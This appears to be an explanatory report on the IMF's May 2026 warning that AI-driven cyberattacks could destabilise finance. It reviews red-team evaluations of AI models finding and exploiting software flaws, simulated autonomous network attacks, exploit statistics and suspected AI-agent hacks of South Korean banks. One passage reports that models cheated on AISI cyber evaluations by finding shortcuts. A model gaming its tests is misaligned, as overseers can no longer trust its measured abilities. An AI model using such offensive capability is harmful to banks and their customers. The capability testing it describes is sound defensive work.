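# The IMF's May 2026 warning that AI-driven cyberattacks could destabilise the financial system

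## What did the IMF say on May 7, 2026?

On May 7, 2026, three International Monetary Fund (IMF) officials warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could turn cyberattacks from a problem for individual banks into a threat to the world's financial system. Their article, *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026), appeared on the IMF's blog one month after the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so capable at hacking that Anthropic gave it only to selected users.

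The IMF is based in Washington and has 191 member countries. In an April 2026 interview, its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said that its staff assess the health of every economy, rich or poor, and that it can lend large sums at short notice to a country in trouble (CBS News, *Full transcript*, 2026). Financial stability matters to both jobs. When banks stop lending or payments stop moving, firms and households unconnected to the original problem suffer too, and a government that has to rescue its banks may end up borrowing from the IMF. The staff therefore look for weaknesses in advance. They assess risks to the world's financial system in the twice-yearly Global Financial Stability Report and examine individual countries' financial sectors, including their cybersecurity.

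### The terms

The article uses terms from both computer security and banking. In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do something it should not. An exploit is code, or a method, that uses the flaw to break into a system or damage it. A patch is a software update that removes the flaw. Anyone with a working exploit can still use it against users who have not installed the patch, and much of the IMF's worry concerns the period before everyone has installed it.

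The IMF distinguishes funding strain at banks from insolvency. A bank is under funding strain when it has difficulty getting or keeping the deposits and loans it needs to meet its payments. It is solvent as long as its assets are worth more than its debts, so that the owners' capital can absorb losses. A solvent bank can still run out of cash, which can then make it insolvent.

An imaginary bank has $100 billion in assets, of which $10 billion is cash and the rest is loans and bonds. It owes $92 billion, which leaves $8 billion of owners' capital. A cyberattack neither steals nor destroys anything of value, but it frightens customers into withdrawing $50 billion (a deliberately extreme figure). The bank's cash covers the first $10 billion. To raise the other $40 billion, the bank has to sell loans and bonds in a hurry. If buyers pay only 80 cents on the dollar, it must sell $50 billion worth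 and loses $10 billion. That loss is more than its capital, so the bank is now insolvent.

The last term, correlated failure, means that many institutions fail or stop working at once because they share a weakness or a supplier. The IMF's *Rising Cyber Threats Pose Serious Concerns for Financial Stability* (2024) describes a small-scale example from 2023, when a ransomware attack (one that locks up data until the victim pays) on a single cloud company caused simultaneous outages at 60 US credit unions.

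### The argument

The article is short and its reasoning runs in four steps.

1. AI cuts the time and money that an attacker needs to find a vulnerability and exploit it. The authors' example is Mythos Preview, which in their account could do both in every major operating system and web browser, even for users who are not experts.
2. Financial firms depend on the same software, the same cloud services and the same networks for payments and data.
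3. Attackers are therefore more likely to find and hit the same weakness at many firms at about the same time. Because exploiting a flaw can be quicker than patching it, all of those firms may be open to attack together.
4. If an attack does reach several institutions at once, confidence, payments, liquidity (the supply of ready cash) and asset prices could all suffer together.

The IMF describes the fourth step in a single sentence, which needs some explanation. When one bank's systems go down, its customers can often pay through another bank, and other banks can lend to it. When the same flaw stops ten banks, there are fewer alternatives. Money that one bank expected from another does not arrive, so a bank that nobody attacked may also run short of cash. Customers of healthy banks start to wonder whether their bank is next. Banks that need cash sell the same kinds of bonds on the same day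 and push the price down, which economists call a fire sale. The lower price reduces the value of what everyone else holds. The IMF calls this combination a "potential macro-financial shock", meaning an event that could disrupt the whole financial system and, through it, the economy.

Some steps in the argument are better supported than others. Few would dispute that financial firms share software and suppliers, and people can test whether particular AI models make hacking cheaper. The step from shared software to simultaneous attacks is more of an inference, because a flaw shared by a thousand banks harms them all only if someone wants to attack them all and does so before the flaw is patched. The IMF claims only that AI raises the likelihood of such attacks.

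They also name two things that limited the danger in May. Few people had access to the most capable hacking models, and the closed, specialised software that financial firms use is harder to attack than open-source code, which anyone can read. The authors expected both protections to weaken quickly as more developers train such models and as models leak, though they gave no date. They also say that AI helps defenders. Banks already use it to detect intrusions and fraud, and developers can use it to catch flaws before they release a program. The article mentions a restricted cyber version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a counterpart to Mythos. Its release is based on the idea that attacks will multiply anyway and that defenders should get good tools fast.

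The IMF draws three points about financial stability from this. The risk is systemic, because attacks grow more dangerous when attackers can find and exploit flaws rapidly and at scale. It crosses sectors, because finance relies on the same digital infrastructure as energy, telecommunications and public services, so a bank with excellent defences still stops working if it loses power or its data connection. The risk is also concentrated, because many institutions rely on a few suppliers, and one exploited weakness at a major software platform or cloud provider can affect many of them. The IMF counts AI models among those suppliers. This complicates AI-assisted defence, because banks that buy protection from the same two or three AI companies take on a new shared dependency.

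As for remedies, the authors want supervisors to prepare for recovery as well as prevention, and governments to cooperate across borders.

### The status of the article

The IMF's blog lists Tobias Adrian, Tamas Gaidosch and Rangachary Ravikumar as the authors. Adrian is the IMF's financial counsellor and directs its monetary and capital markets department. Gaidosch is a senior cybersecurity expert there and Ravikumar a senior financial sector expert. Member governments did not vote on the warning, and the blog carries a standing notice that its articles express the views of their authors and not necessarily those of the IMF or its Executive Board, which represents the member countries.

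The article gives no probability of a systemic attack, no loss figure and no count of exposed institutions. It contains no figures except the version number of OpenAI's model.

Newspapers most often quoted a sentence near the top of the May 7 text, which states that "IMF analysis" suggests extreme losses from cyber incidents could cause funding strains, raise doubts about solvency and disrupt wider markets. This almost certainly refers to older work, though readers could take it for a new study of AI. An IMF blog post from April 2024 has a nearly identical sentence, about extreme losses that could cause companies funding problems and endanger their solvency, and attributes the finding to a chapter of that month's Global Financial Stability Report. The chapter, by Barbosa, Chen and colleagues, used records of cyber incidents collected up to February 2024 at companies of every kind, not only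 banks. Its estimates of extreme losses are serious evidence about what cyber incidents can cost, but not about what Mythos-class models will add, because the data end more than two years before Anthropic announced Mythos.

### The headlines

Several outlets strengthened the IMF's warning in their headlines. City AM's *IMF warns AI cyberattacks could trigger global financial crisis*, Computer Weekly's *AI cyber attack threatens global financial crisis, warns International Monetary Fund* and, on May 13, Cyber Daily's *IMF says AI cyber attacks could cause a global financial crisis* (2026) all refer to a crisis, a word that does not appear in the IMF's article.

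The headlines had some basis. The authors write that AI-driven cyber risks could destabilise the financial system, which is roughly what most people mean by a financial crisis. But they add the condition "if not managed carefully", describe the shock as "potential", and expect the chain of effects only if several institutions go down at the same time. The headlines left out these conditions. Computer Weekly told its readers that the source was a blog post by senior officials, whereas City AM called it a "new report".

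A wire story of May 8 kept closer to the text. It ran in Malaysia as The Star's *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI-powered threats to global financial system* (2026) and in Pakistan as Dawn's *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI cyber threats* (2026). The problem is the word "inevitable" in the headlines. The authors say attackers will inevitably breach defences, and argue that banks should therefore be able to contain an intrusion and recover from it. Breaches at individual financial firms happen all the time, but a threat to the global financial system is much larger, and the authors never describe it as certain. The wire story also called the blog article a "report" and a "study", which makes the missing estimates harder to notice.

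### From April 2024 to October 2026

Much of the argument had appeared in the April 2024 chapter, where Barbosa and colleagues set out three ways a cyber incident at one institution could threaten the whole system: people lose confidence, nobody else can supply the service that has stopped, and financial and technological links spread the damage. The chapter mentioned AI briefly, as one of several developments that made the risk worse, and noted that cyber incidents had "thus far" not been systemic. The 2026 article adds that AI makes hacking faster and cheaper, which could lead to many simultaneous attacks.

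Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 prompted the warning. Within days, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve held an urgent meeting with Wall Street leaders about the model. Margaret Brennan of CBS asked Georgieva about the meeting in an interview that aired on April 12. Georgieva replied that the world did not have the ability "to protect the international monetary system against massive cyber risks" and that "time is not our friend on this one". She said the risks had been growing exponentially, though she did not quantify this, and called on the major central banks to work together. CBS News' *IMF chief concerned about cybersecurity risks posed by Anthropic's AI model Mythos* linked her remarks to Mythos.

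Two days later, amid worry about Anthropic's models at the IMF's spring meetings, Adrian advised governments to stay at the frontier of these threats and be ready to act, according to PYMNTS's *IMF Warns Governments to Keep Close Watch on AI Threats*. The May 7 article, published three weeks after that, reads like a written version of what its lead author and his boss had been saying in public, with the reasoning added.

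Stan (2026), in *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos*, reports that Georgieva said in June that advanced AI models like Mythos "can be used to destroy the financial system" and that Mythos was "just the beginning". She added that patching costs money, which governments with strained budgets may lack. "Destroy" is much stronger than any wording in the IMF's written work on the subject, though she was describing what someone could do with the technology and did not predict that anyone would do it.

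A fuller version of the argument followed on June 30 in a 20-page IMF Note, a format meant for quick analysis. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) make the May argument more precisely. They write that the main danger is less new types of attack than scale, because attackers can use familiar methods faster, more often and against more targets. They discuss Mythos only in a box and an annex, as an illustration of a broader shift, so their case depends less on one company's product than the May article did. They cite outside data on how quickly attackers move, but still give no IMF estimate of how likely a systemic attack is or what it would cost. The Note carries the same disclaimer as the blog.

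Five people wrote the Note, including all three who wrote the May piece. Ravikumar had also worked on the 2024 chapter, and Mahvash Qureshi, who co-wrote the Note, had helped supervise that chapter. The agreement between these documents is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks, because a small group of colleagues wrote most of them.

On July 23, *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (Adrian, 2026) listed closer international cooperation on cyber defence among three priorities for central banks. The Global Financial Stability Report, which had given cyber risk its own chapter in 2024, ranked it among the main dangers to the financial system in October 2026. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) presents the October report's three rising risks: a fall in the prices of AI-related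 assets, a sharper rise in the interest rates that governments pay, and cyberattacks.

The October report includes a condition much like the one in May. 耿 and 刘 (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险*, that the three risks do not necessarily threaten financial stability by themselves, but could become systemic if existing market weaknesses amplify them. Vamvakidis and Wu call cyber disruption a growing source of systemic risk, and link those words to the May 7 blog article.

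## How much faster and cheaper can AI find and exploit software flaws?

The IMF's argument starts from the claim that advanced AI models can "dramatically reduce the time and cost" of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. When the article came out, the evidence for this was mostly Anthropic's own testing of Mythos Preview, plus one evaluation by a British government institute. That evidence is strong for exploiting flaws, but it is less clear how much Mythos Preview improved on earlier models at finding them, because those models were already good at it.

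### From a flaw to an attack

An attacker starting from nothing has roughly four jobs to do. The first is to find an error in a program, by reading its code or by feeding it odd input until it misbehaves. Most errors are harmless, so the second is to work out whether this one gives any real control over the program. The third is to build an exploit, which may have to combine two, three or four flaws, because modern operating systems and browsers have several layers of protection and one flaw often gets an attacker past only one of them. The last is to use the exploit on a victim, which usually means breaking into one computer and moving through the network to something worth stealing or stopping.

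Programs called fuzzers have automated part of the search for years. They feed software millions of random inputs and record the crashes. But until recently, a person had to work out by hand how to turn a crash into an exploit. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that this takes a skilled researcher days to weeks for each flaw, even when the flaw is already public. They tested the model at Anthropic and describe its finds as the kind that previously only expert professionals could make.

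Public flaws matter as much as secret ones here, because anyone who studies a patch can see where the error was. Organisations that were slow to install patches were protected partly by the shortage of people who could quickly turn a patch into an exploit.

### The scores the IMF quoted

Adrian and colleagues report in their June Note that Mythos Preview scored 84 percent on an exploit test using the Firefox 147 browser, compared with 15.2 percent for the previous leading model. Mythos Preview also scored 83.1 percent on the CyberGym test and 100 percent on the Cybench test. Anthropic had already published all three scores in the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's tests and risks.

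The Firefox test is the most informative. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a set of crashes in Firefox 147, which the browser's maker, Mozilla, fixed in the next version. Anthropic sorted the crashes into 50 categories and gave the model being tested five attempts at each, for 250 in total. To succeed fully, the model had to copy a secret file, which required making the browser's JavaScript engine (the part that runs web pages' code) execute instructions it should never execute.

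Mythos Preview produced a complete exploit 181 times, or in 72.4 percent of attempts. It gained partial control in another 29 attempts, and the IMF's 84 percent combines the two. The 15.2 percent for Opus 4.6 is nearly all partial control, with only two complete exploits. Complete exploits therefore rose from two to 181, a much larger jump than the five- or sixfold improvement the IMF's comparison suggests.

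But the test was easier than attacking an up-to-date copy of Firefox, so the 84 percent figure doesn't measure the chance of breaking into one. Anthropic left out some defences, including the sandbox, which keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two and ran the test again, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. Across both versions of the test, it could exploit four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, unreliably.

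CyberGym measures how well a model can reproduce known flaws, using 1,507 tasks taken from real open-source software. In each task, the model gets a description of a flaw and has to trigger it. Anthropic first reported a score of 67 percent for Opus 4.6 and later raised it to 74 percent, which cut the new model's lead roughly in half.

Cybench is a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. Anthropic let Mythos Preview try 35 of them ten times each, and the model solved every puzzle every time. A perfect score can't show whether a model could solve harder puzzles, and Anthropic called the test no longer informative enough.

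Carlini and colleagues also ran a broader trial on about a thousand open-source projects, with one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 places where a program takes in data. They graded the worst crash on a scale from one to five, where five means complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level three once. Mythos Preview reached level five on ten separate targets, all fully patched. Even at that low success rate, an attacker who can pay for 7,000 attempts gets ten ways in.

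### Old flaws in well-tested software

Competition puzzles have known answers, which a model may have seen in training. Anthropic's researchers therefore tested the model on flaws that nobody had reported. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, gave the model a prompt of about a sentence asking it to find a vulnerability, and let it work alone. They ran many copies at once on different files, and another copy filtered out the trivial reports.

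The best-known result was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used to run firewalls. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another result was a 16-year-old flaw, missed by fuzzers and human reviewers, in FFmpeg, the software that most large video services use to process video. Both discoveries are impressive, but neither flaw gives an attacker control of a computer, and Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

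A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, is better evidence for what worries the IMF. Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote an exploit that let anyone on the internet take full control of certain servers without logging in. This took several hours and no human help after the first request. The success was partly luck, because the usual protections didn't apply to that code. An outside company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw with a person guiding it.

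Mythos Preview also failed at some tasks that matter for finance. It found a flaw in the software that keeps one cloud customer's programs separate from another's, but could not turn it into a working exploit.

### What a flaw costs

Carlini and colleagues report that a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and turned up the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. If "several dozen" means about 40, each finding cost at most $500, though they do not say how serious the others were. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but they point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. They put the cost of several hundred runs on FFmpeg at about $10,000.

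An exploit for Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, offers the best comparison with a human expert. Mythos Preview turned a publicly known flaw into a working exploit in less than a day for less than $2,000. If an expert costs $100 an hour (an assumption, and a low one for this kind of skill), three days of work would cost $2,400 and three weeks would cost $12,000. On those figures, the expert would cost roughly 1.2 to six times as much as the model.

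Counting failed attempts narrows the price gap between the model and human experts. The exploit came from a batch of 40 flaws, of which the model exploited a little more than half. If failures cost as much as successes, the price rises to as much as $4,000 per exploit, more than an expert who takes three days would charge. The price also excludes the Anthropic researchers' time, including several days spent checking the exploits and writing them up.

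AI does save money in this example, but not an enormous amount. I expect time and the scarcity of experts to matter more to an attacker. One expert who needs a week per flaw would take most of a year to work through 40 flaws, whereas 40 copies of a model can work on them all at once.

### "Every major operating system and web browser"

The IMF's description of what Mythos could do, "even when used by non-experts", closely follows Carlini and colleagues but combines two of their claims. The first is that the model could find and exploit flaws in every major system when a user directed it to. The second is that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to look for serious flaws overnight and woke up to a complete, working exploit. Carlini and colleagues do not report that those engineers broke into every major system, and an engineer at an AI company has far more technical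 knowledge than an ordinary member of the public.

The model's success also depended on the type of exploit. On Linux, it could not turn any flaw that could be reached remotely into a working attack, even after several thousand scans. It did build exploits that give someone with an ordinary account on a machine full control of it. For browsers, it built the core of the exploits on its own, and Anthropic's staff then worked with it to make them more severe.

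Outsiders could check little of this in April, because more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic withheld the details. Anthropic published digital fingerprints of some of its reports so readers could later confirm that the reports had existed. The June Note's figure of "thousands" of high-severity flaws is partly an extrapolation. Human reviewers had checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of them.

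*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, is the most careful outside review. It combined about 15 cyber tests, most of which measure exploitation, into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the existing trend. The margin of error is wide, from three to 13 months, but even the low end is a real advance.

Epoch AI was less sure about discovery. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But those organisations had just received a lot of free computing from Anthropic to look for flaws, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of them. The security start-up AISLE claimed that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found one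 minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did notably better than the AI tools the project had used before.

Curl is a hard test because earlier tools had already searched it for flaws. It is still evidence against the idea that Mythos Preview could find flaws that no other model could. The model's clearer advantage was in showing which flaws were real and dangerous, which saves attackers as much work as it saves defenders.

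*The AI Security Landscape*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, a trade body for AI developers, describes the recent gains as in line with long-term trends rather than a jump. It cites a forecast from early 2025 that correctly predicted scores on a software engineering test. That test measures general programming, so it is weaker evidence about hacking than Epoch AI's index. The disagreement matters less to the IMF's warning than it seems, because a steady trend this steep would bring the same capabilities a few months later.

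### The British evaluation

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* on April 13, 2026. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025.

AISI also built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack on it, from initial reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of its ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. This tests the last of the attacker's jobs, which the Firefox and CyberGym scores do not measure.

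The simulation began with the attacker already inside the network. It had no defenders watching, none of the usual defensive software, and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Large banks usually have well-defended networks. In their box on Mythos, Adrian and colleagues report the completed attack but don't mention the lack of defenders or the seven incomplete attempts.

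Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office systems before it reached the machinery.

### Later models

A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in three of ten. Epoch AI identifies the newer version of Mythos Preview as the one Anthropic's partners had been using since April 7, so the April 13 figures that the IMF cited in June understated what the partners' model could do.

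AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that the best models complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year instead of nearly threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat that trend, though AISI could not tell whether they marked a new one.

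Newer models have surpassed Mythos Preview. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, runs a set of long, multi-stage attack scenarios called CyScenarioBench. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that scores from different developers are comparable. The table combines Epoch AI's June figures with those in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which evaluates a later OpenAI model.

| Model | Average success on CyScenarioBench | Reported by |
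|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | Irregular |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 29.2% | Epoch AI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.7% | Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | Irregular |

If the scenarios did not change between June and the later test, GPT-6 Astra succeeded about twice as often as the model that prompted the IMF's warning. Irregular also gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges on real, current software and devices with no planted flaws. It solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system and a mobile device. It solved none of the challenges in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

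Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 matches or outperforms Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. Claude Opus 5, a cheaper model released in July, came close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws but remained well behind at exploiting them. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the gap in exploitation was deliberate.

Prices have also fallen. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a full-length run at the 32-step attack at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Twenty hours of the $100-an-hour expert's time would cost $2,000. This comparison overstates the models' advantage because, on average, none of the three completed the attack, but at $1.19 a run an attacker can afford many failed attempts.

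### When the tests run out

Cybench was the first test to stop being useful, and Epoch AI suspects that scores on CyberGym are also close to their ceiling, because some of its tasks are too vague for anyone to solve as intended. In AISI's set of shorter tasks, Mythos Preview completed the six longest on every attempt, even under a tight limit on computing.

Adrian and colleagues warn that financial supervisors may rely on test scores that no longer distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one. By June, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview already scored about equally on several tests, both near the maximum, and the gap between them appeared only on harder ones. According to Anthropic, one of these harder tests, ExploitGym, measures whether models can exploit 898 real flaws that developers have since patched.

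Scores on harder tests can still be too high or too low. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and a model that finds a shortcut can pass without the skill the test is meant to measure. Limits on computing make models look weaker than they are.

### More attacks of a familiar kind

The test results fit the June Note's view that AI mainly multiplies known kinds of attack. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview's exploits used well-understood techniques, although the particular flaws and combinations were new. Mozilla, which used the model on Firefox, rated it as highly as elite human researchers but saw no entirely new classes of flaw.

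A bank's usual defences still work against each individual attack. A patch closes a flaw whether a person or a model wrote the exploit, and dividing up a network still slows an intruder down. But banks face more attacks and have less time to respond to each. Security teams could once wait a month to patch a moderately serious flaw, because few people had the skill to exploit it, and they have now lost much of that margin.

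Carlini and colleagues expect AI to weaken defences that make an attack tedious rather than impossible, because a model can keep doing repetitive work that would tire a person. They also expect that computer security will eventually need rebuilding from the ground up. Adrian and colleagues at the IMF say only that they cannot rule out a fundamental overhaul in the medium term.

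## Are real attackers already moving faster?

Attackers exploit new software flaws sooner than they did in 2018. But the IMF's figures overstate the recent change, and most of the measured speed-up happened before AI models were good at hacking. The clearest evidence of AI in attacks on banks comes from South Korea in the autumn of 2026, where publicly available models and poor basic security were enough for the attacks to succeed.

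### The Zero Day Clock

Most publicly known flaws in widely used software have a CVE number, which identifies them in a shared international catalogue. Time to exploit is the gap between a flaw's public disclosure and its first confirmed use in an attack. A flaw that attackers use on or before the day of disclosure is a zero-day, and the zero-day rate is the share of exploited flaws that are zero-days.

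In their June Note, Adrian and colleagues plotted both measures for every year since 2018. Their data came from the Zero Day Clock, a website that Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig created, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI*. Zero Day Clock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide* describes the method. The site uses the date a flaw appeared in the US government's vulnerability database as the disclosure date. It keeps only the flaws that a US government list or the security company VulnCheck has confirmed as exploited, about 1.5 percent of the total. The mean leaves out the highest and lowest 5 percent of values.

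| Year in the CVE number | Exploited flaws | Median time to exploit | Mean time to exploit | Zero-day rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 days | 830 days | 19% |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 days | 304 days | 31% |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 days | 127 days | 42% |
| 2025 | 483 | 0 days | 21 days | 54% |
| 2026 (part of the year) | 44 | 0 days | 2.4 days | 68% |

In October, Vamvakidis and Wu gave the IMF's most striking figures for this trend. They wrote that in more than 70 percent of the cases reported so far in 2026, software providers had almost no time to patch a flaw before attackers exploited it. In 2021 the share was less than half as large, and providers "typically" had almost 300 days. Vamvakidis and Wu name no source, but they probably used a later version of the clock's data, since its 2021 figures of 31 percent and 304 days closely match theirs.

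If so, "typically" is the wrong word, because the 304 days is a mean that a few very late attacks pull upwards. Attackers had used half of the 2021 flaws within 68 days. The count also starts when a flaw enters the database, and by then the provider has often released a patch. For those flaws, the gap measures how long customers had to install the patch, not how long the provider had to write it.

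### Why recent years look faster than they were

The 68 percent for 2026 covers only the 44 flaws known to have been attacked, about 30 of which were zero-days. Known zero-days are a much smaller share of all new flaws, because there are no known attacks on the great majority of them.

Recent flaws have also had little time to be exploited late. Suppose that ten flaws become public on January 1 and that attackers eventually use all ten. They use three on the first day and the others after 10, 50, 100, 300, 540, 800 and 1,200 days. These invented numbers roughly match the real results for 2021. Here is what a researcher would find at different dates:

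| When the researcher counts | Flaws known to be exploited | Mean time to exploit | Zero-day rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 20 days | 4 | 2.5 days | 75% |
| After 1 year | 7 | 66 days | 43% |
| After 3 years | 9 | 200 days | 33% |
| After 4 years | 10 | 300 days | 30% |

The attackers behave identically in every row. The early count looks alarming only because the slow attacks haven't happened yet.

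The clock has this problem because it assigns each flaw to the year in its CVE number, not the year of the attack. If somebody first exploits a 2026 flaw in 2029, the 2026 average will rise. The real figures for 2026 are close to those in the 20-day row, so they are weak evidence that attackers sped up this year.

The bias can't explain the whole trend, though. Flaws from 2023 have had about three years to be exploited late, and their mean is 127 days, well below the 200 days in the invented example. Their zero-day rate is also higher, at 42 percent against 33 percent. So some of the acceleration between 2021 and 2023 looks real.

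By August the clock's mean for 2026 had fallen to minus 23 hours. Late attacks that haven't happened yet are missing from the data, and their absence can turn an average negative. If attackers exploit one flaw ten days before disclosure and another a hundred days after it, the average is plus 45 days, but until the second attack happens it is minus ten. Gerlach (2026), in *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock*, accepts that the missing attacks make recent years look faster, but wrongly argues that they cannot turn an average negative. Gerlach's company sells tools for finding flaws before release, so it has a commercial interest in a negative figure.

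Records for the early years, by contrast, make attackers look slower than they were. A blogger who works on the rival database VulnDB points out in *Zero Day Clock – All The Pieces Matter* (2026) that hardly anyone kept a systematic list of exploited flaws in 2018. The US government's list began only in November 2021, so an attack from 2018 may have been recorded years after it happened.

Disclosure dates are also a problem. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* that attackers exploit some flaws after a public advisory but before the CVE entry comes out. These flaws look like zero-days in the data even though defenders had a warning. The VulnDB blogger found 320 zero-days for 2024 on the clock and only 89 in VulnDB. As a competitor, VulnDB has an interest in finding fault with the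 clock, but Google's count is also much lower than the clock's. Google tracked 90 zero-days in 2025, 15 percent more than in 2024, according to Critical Start's *Understanding and Defending Against Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*.

### Counting by the date of the attack

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) groups flaws by when evidence of exploitation first appeared, which avoids the problem of unfinished years. It is a useful check on the clock because the clock draws partly on VulnCheck's records.

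By this count, the share of flaws that attackers exploited on or before the day of CVE publication rose from about 24 percent in 2024 to 28.9 percent in 2025, then fell to 23.4 percent in the first half of 2026. That is a third of the IMF's October figure, and it moved in the other direction. Evidence of exploitation first appeared for 495 flaws in those six months, and 148 of them had been public for more than a year, so a bank that patches only the newest flaws would miss them.

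VulnCheck found that the median delay between a flaw's publication and its known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Attackers may have sped up. The drop may also reflect a 45 percent rise in the number of flaws published in six months, because when more flaws are new, more of the ones attackers pick will be new too. The number exploited rose by only 10 percent. About 200 were exploited within 31 days of publication, much the same as in 2024 and 2025.

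So far, attackers have made little visible use of the flaws that AI has found for defenders. VulnCheck counted 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery and could confirm that attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3 percent), which is close to the rate for all flaws. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) likewise reported at the start of September that companies such as Microsoft were issuing more patches, but that nobody had yet observed widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws. Exploitation often comes months or years later, so it is too early to treat either result as reassurance about the flaws of 2026.

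### Most of the fall came before capable AI

Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, also tracks time to exploit. *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026) lists Mandiant's figures as 63 days in 2018–19, 44 in 2020, 32 in 2021–22, five in 2023, minus one in 2024 and an estimated minus seven in 2025.

Of the 70-day fall, 58 days had occurred by 2023. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles before April 2025, so human attackers with ordinary software must account for most of the decline. In May 2023, for example, the ransomware group Cl0p began exploiting a previously unknown flaw in MOVEit, a widely used file-transfer program, before the program's maker had published a warning.

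AI may have contributed to the decline since 2023, but these averages can't separate its effect from a trend that was already under way. They support patching faster more strongly than they support blaming AI. The IMF's May warning doesn't depend on AI having caused the earlier fall. New models are arriving when defenders already have very little time, and a further drop in the average would not by itself be evidence that AI was responsible.

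### What CrowdStrike measured

Adrian and colleagues also cite the security company CrowdStrike on "breakout time", the interval between an intruder's first break-in and their move to another system on the same network. In 2025 it averaged 29 minutes for criminal attackers, and the fastest case took 27 seconds, according to CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report*.

CrowdStrike reported a 65 percent increase in speed over the year, which implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024 and a reduction of 40 percent. The Note instead describes the change as a 65 percent reduction, which would put the 2024 average at 83 minutes. The change is still large, and a security team that takes an hour to respond to an alarm will usually be too late.

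CrowdStrike also reported that activity by attackers who use AI rose 89 percent between 2024 and 2025. The increase is hard to interpret without knowing how many such attacks there were in 2024. The figure would also rise if attackers were only using AI for routine tasks, as everyone else does. CrowdStrike sells protection against these attackers, and both figures predate Mythos Preview. The non-commercial evidence, from regulators and government agencies, mostly concerns individual attacks.

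Adrian and colleagues note that most of the intrusions in CrowdStrike's data involved no malicious software. The intruders moved through authorised routes and trusted systems. Patching software faster does little to stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password.

### The attacks in South Korea

The first reports of a wave of hacks at South Korean financial firms emerged on September 30, 2026. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, called it the first known example of AI agents hacking the financial sector. An AI agent is a model that can carry out a series of actions on a computer by itself. President Lee Jae Myung said there were signs that agents were used in at least some of the attacks.

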